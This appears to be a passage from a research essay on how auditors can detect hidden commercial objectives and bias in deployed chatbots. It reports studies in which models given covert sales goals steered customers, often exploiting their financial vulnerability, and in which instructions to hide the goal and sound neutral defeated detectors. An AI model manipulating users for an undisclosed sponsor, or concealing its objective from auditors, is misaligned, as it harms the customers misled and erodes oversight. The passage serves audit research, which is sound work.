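Auditors looking for undisclosed objectives might naturally start with commercial ones, but public evidence on deployed systems is limited. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ChatGPT could show some users labelled ads below its replies as of May 2026. The paper found no public documentation of a working system that auctions places for advertisers inside the generated text. Auditors could study the labelled ads by running paired ads, as on Facebook, but they would need a different test for a sponsor's influence on the reply itself.

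Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, ran such a test on 15 models. In one of their 540 scenarios, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, one model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers added a hidden instruction to get the customer to take the voucher, the model recommended the voucher and gave the customer's shortage of money as a reason.

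They always set the goal to the option the model had not recommended, so that they could trace a change in its recommendation to the instruction. To see whether the model treated vulnerable customers differently, they changed one sentence in the customer's message, for example from "Money is extremely tight for me right now" to "Money is not an issue for me right now". They counted how often the model used the customer's situation to push the goal.

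Suppose that without a goal, 2% of replies do this for either kind of customer. With a goal, the figure rises to 22% for customers who are short of money and 12% for the others. The targeting effect is then (22 − 2) − (12 − 2) = 10 points. In the nine open models, the actual effect was 10.4 points for customers who were short of money and 6.7 points for anxious customers. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were targeted slightly less than those who said they knew a lot.

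The basic instruction told the models which option to sell but did not mention money or anxiety. The models identified the customers' weak points without being told to. If an auditor found that a company's chatbot put more pressure on poorer customers, the disparity would be real, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the company had asked for it.

Jiang and colleagues also trained programs to tell from the reply alone whether a push came from an operator's goal or from the model's own tendencies. The last column below gives the probability that the program scores a random push with a goal behind it as more suspicious than a random one without, where guessing would give 50%.

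| Instruction to the open models | Replies that push the goal | Success in tracing a push to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% | – |
| Sell this option | 54.1% | 94.9% |
| Sell it, because it is company policy | 62.5% | 95.9% |
| Sell it, and earn points for success | 69.3% | 98.4% |
| Sell it, but hide the goal and sound neutral | 26.2% | 61.2% |

Success fell to 53.3%, little better than guessing, when commercial models had hidden goals. Programs trained on several styles of instruction reached 84.3%, so hidden goals do leave traces, but an auditor has to have seen similar ones before. As in ad delivery, the harmful pattern was easier to find than the objective behind it. Recognising that a reply exploited a customer's situation was much easier than identifying the goal, and hiding the goal hardly affected this.

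For some models, finding no pattern was also uninformative. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever the instruction. An auditor of a chatbot built on that model might find no pattern and wrongly conclude that the operator had no sales goal.

The wording of a user's request also affects how much a model favors sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. When the user added a request of about thirty tokens for a comparison table, the sponsor's advantage disappeared in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. An auditor who asked for comparison tables would therefore miss most of the effect. Auditors could instead send each question with and without the request and use the difference as a sign of sponsorship.

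Jiang and colleagues wrote the hidden instructions themselves, so their results show what models would do for an operator with a sales goal, but not how many operators have one. Their programs also examined only one conversation at a time. An auditor could instead ask an airline's chatbot the same question 200 times and compare its answers with those of the underlying model. If the chatbot recommended the voucher 80 times and the underlying model never did, the airline's set-up would almost certainly be responsible.

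That set-up might contain a sales goal, or a rule that the customer's ticket is not refundable. The auditor could ask about a clearly refundable ticket, then raise the voucher's value above the refund's. An assistant whose objective was to save the customer money would switch to the voucher only once it was worth more than the refund.

### How the auditor's position differs from ad delivery

| | Advertising platform | Language model |
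|---|---|---|
| Changing one input | The auditor buys another pair of ads | The auditor edits the prompt and sends it again |
| Results | Totals for each group | Every reply in full |
| The user's race or gender | The auditor often has to estimate it | The auditor writes it into the prompt |
| Other parties | Rival advertisers affect every auction | None in a direct test, but an operator may add instructions |
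| Ranking rule | Meta has published an outline | Developers have no equivalent formula to publish |
| Settings an auditor can switch | Budget and a menu of goals | No budget and no menu of goals |

The auditor of a language model has the advantage in the first three rows. Gao and colleagues could compare 24,024 pairs on each model, while Ali and colleagues ran dozens of ad campaigns. Infra-marginality is not a problem either, because both candidates in a pair have the same résumé, so their qualifications cannot explain any difference in how the model treats them.

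The ad auditor has the advantage in the last two rows. In the Facebook job audits, researchers could switch the goal from conversions to reach. The closest equivalent for a language model is to write a goal into its instructions, as Jiang and colleagues did. But this adds to whatever goal the model learned in training, which the auditor can't switch off.

A language model's reply also has more possible causes than an ad's place in an auction. The model may be imitating text it was trained on, doing what earned high scores in training, or following instructions that the user can't see. The training scores themselves often combine several measures, such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Auditors know from Meta's formula how bids, predictions and quality scores combine, but nobody has a similar formula for the influences on a model's reply.

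### Four explanations for one gap

Suppose a company's screening assistant advances Black-named candidates 10 percentage points more often than white-named candidates with the same résumés. The table lists four possible explanations and the results an auditor would expect from three tests under each. In the second test, the auditor again leaves out the company's instructions and uses a version of the model from before the developer trained it on ratings.

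| Explanation | Same model without the company's instructions | Earlier version of the model | Names matched for social class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model imitates patterns in its training text | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Training on ratings rewarded the preference | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap remains |
| The company's hidden instructions ask for it | Gap disappears | Gap disappears | Gap remains |
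| The model responds to the social class a name suggests | Gap remains | Could go either way | Gap disappears |

For every pair of explanations, at least one test can tell them apart. Removing the company's instructions distinguishes the third explanation from the others, and matching the names distinguishes the fourth. Testing the earlier version of the model then distinguishes imitation from training on ratings. If the gap has several causes, a test may shrink it without removing it. For example, if training on ratings and the company's instructions both contribute, part of the gap will remain when the auditor leaves out the instructions.

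Any customer who can submit résumés could run the test with matched names. To test the model without the company's instructions, the auditor has to know which model the company uses and be able to buy access to it. The auditor can test the earlier version only if the developer has released it, which is more common for open models than for commercial ones. That version may also be bad at following instructions, so the auditor might have to compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as continuations of a recruiter's notes.

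Even if all three tests pointed to training on ratings, the auditor would not know which ratings were responsible. Raters might have preferred answers that favoured Black candidates, or a separate safety score might have penalised rejecting them. The two could produce the same decisions on every résumé the auditor tried, as clicks and applications could in the earlier example of four ad optimisers. Only the developer could remove one of the scores, retrain the model and repeat the test.
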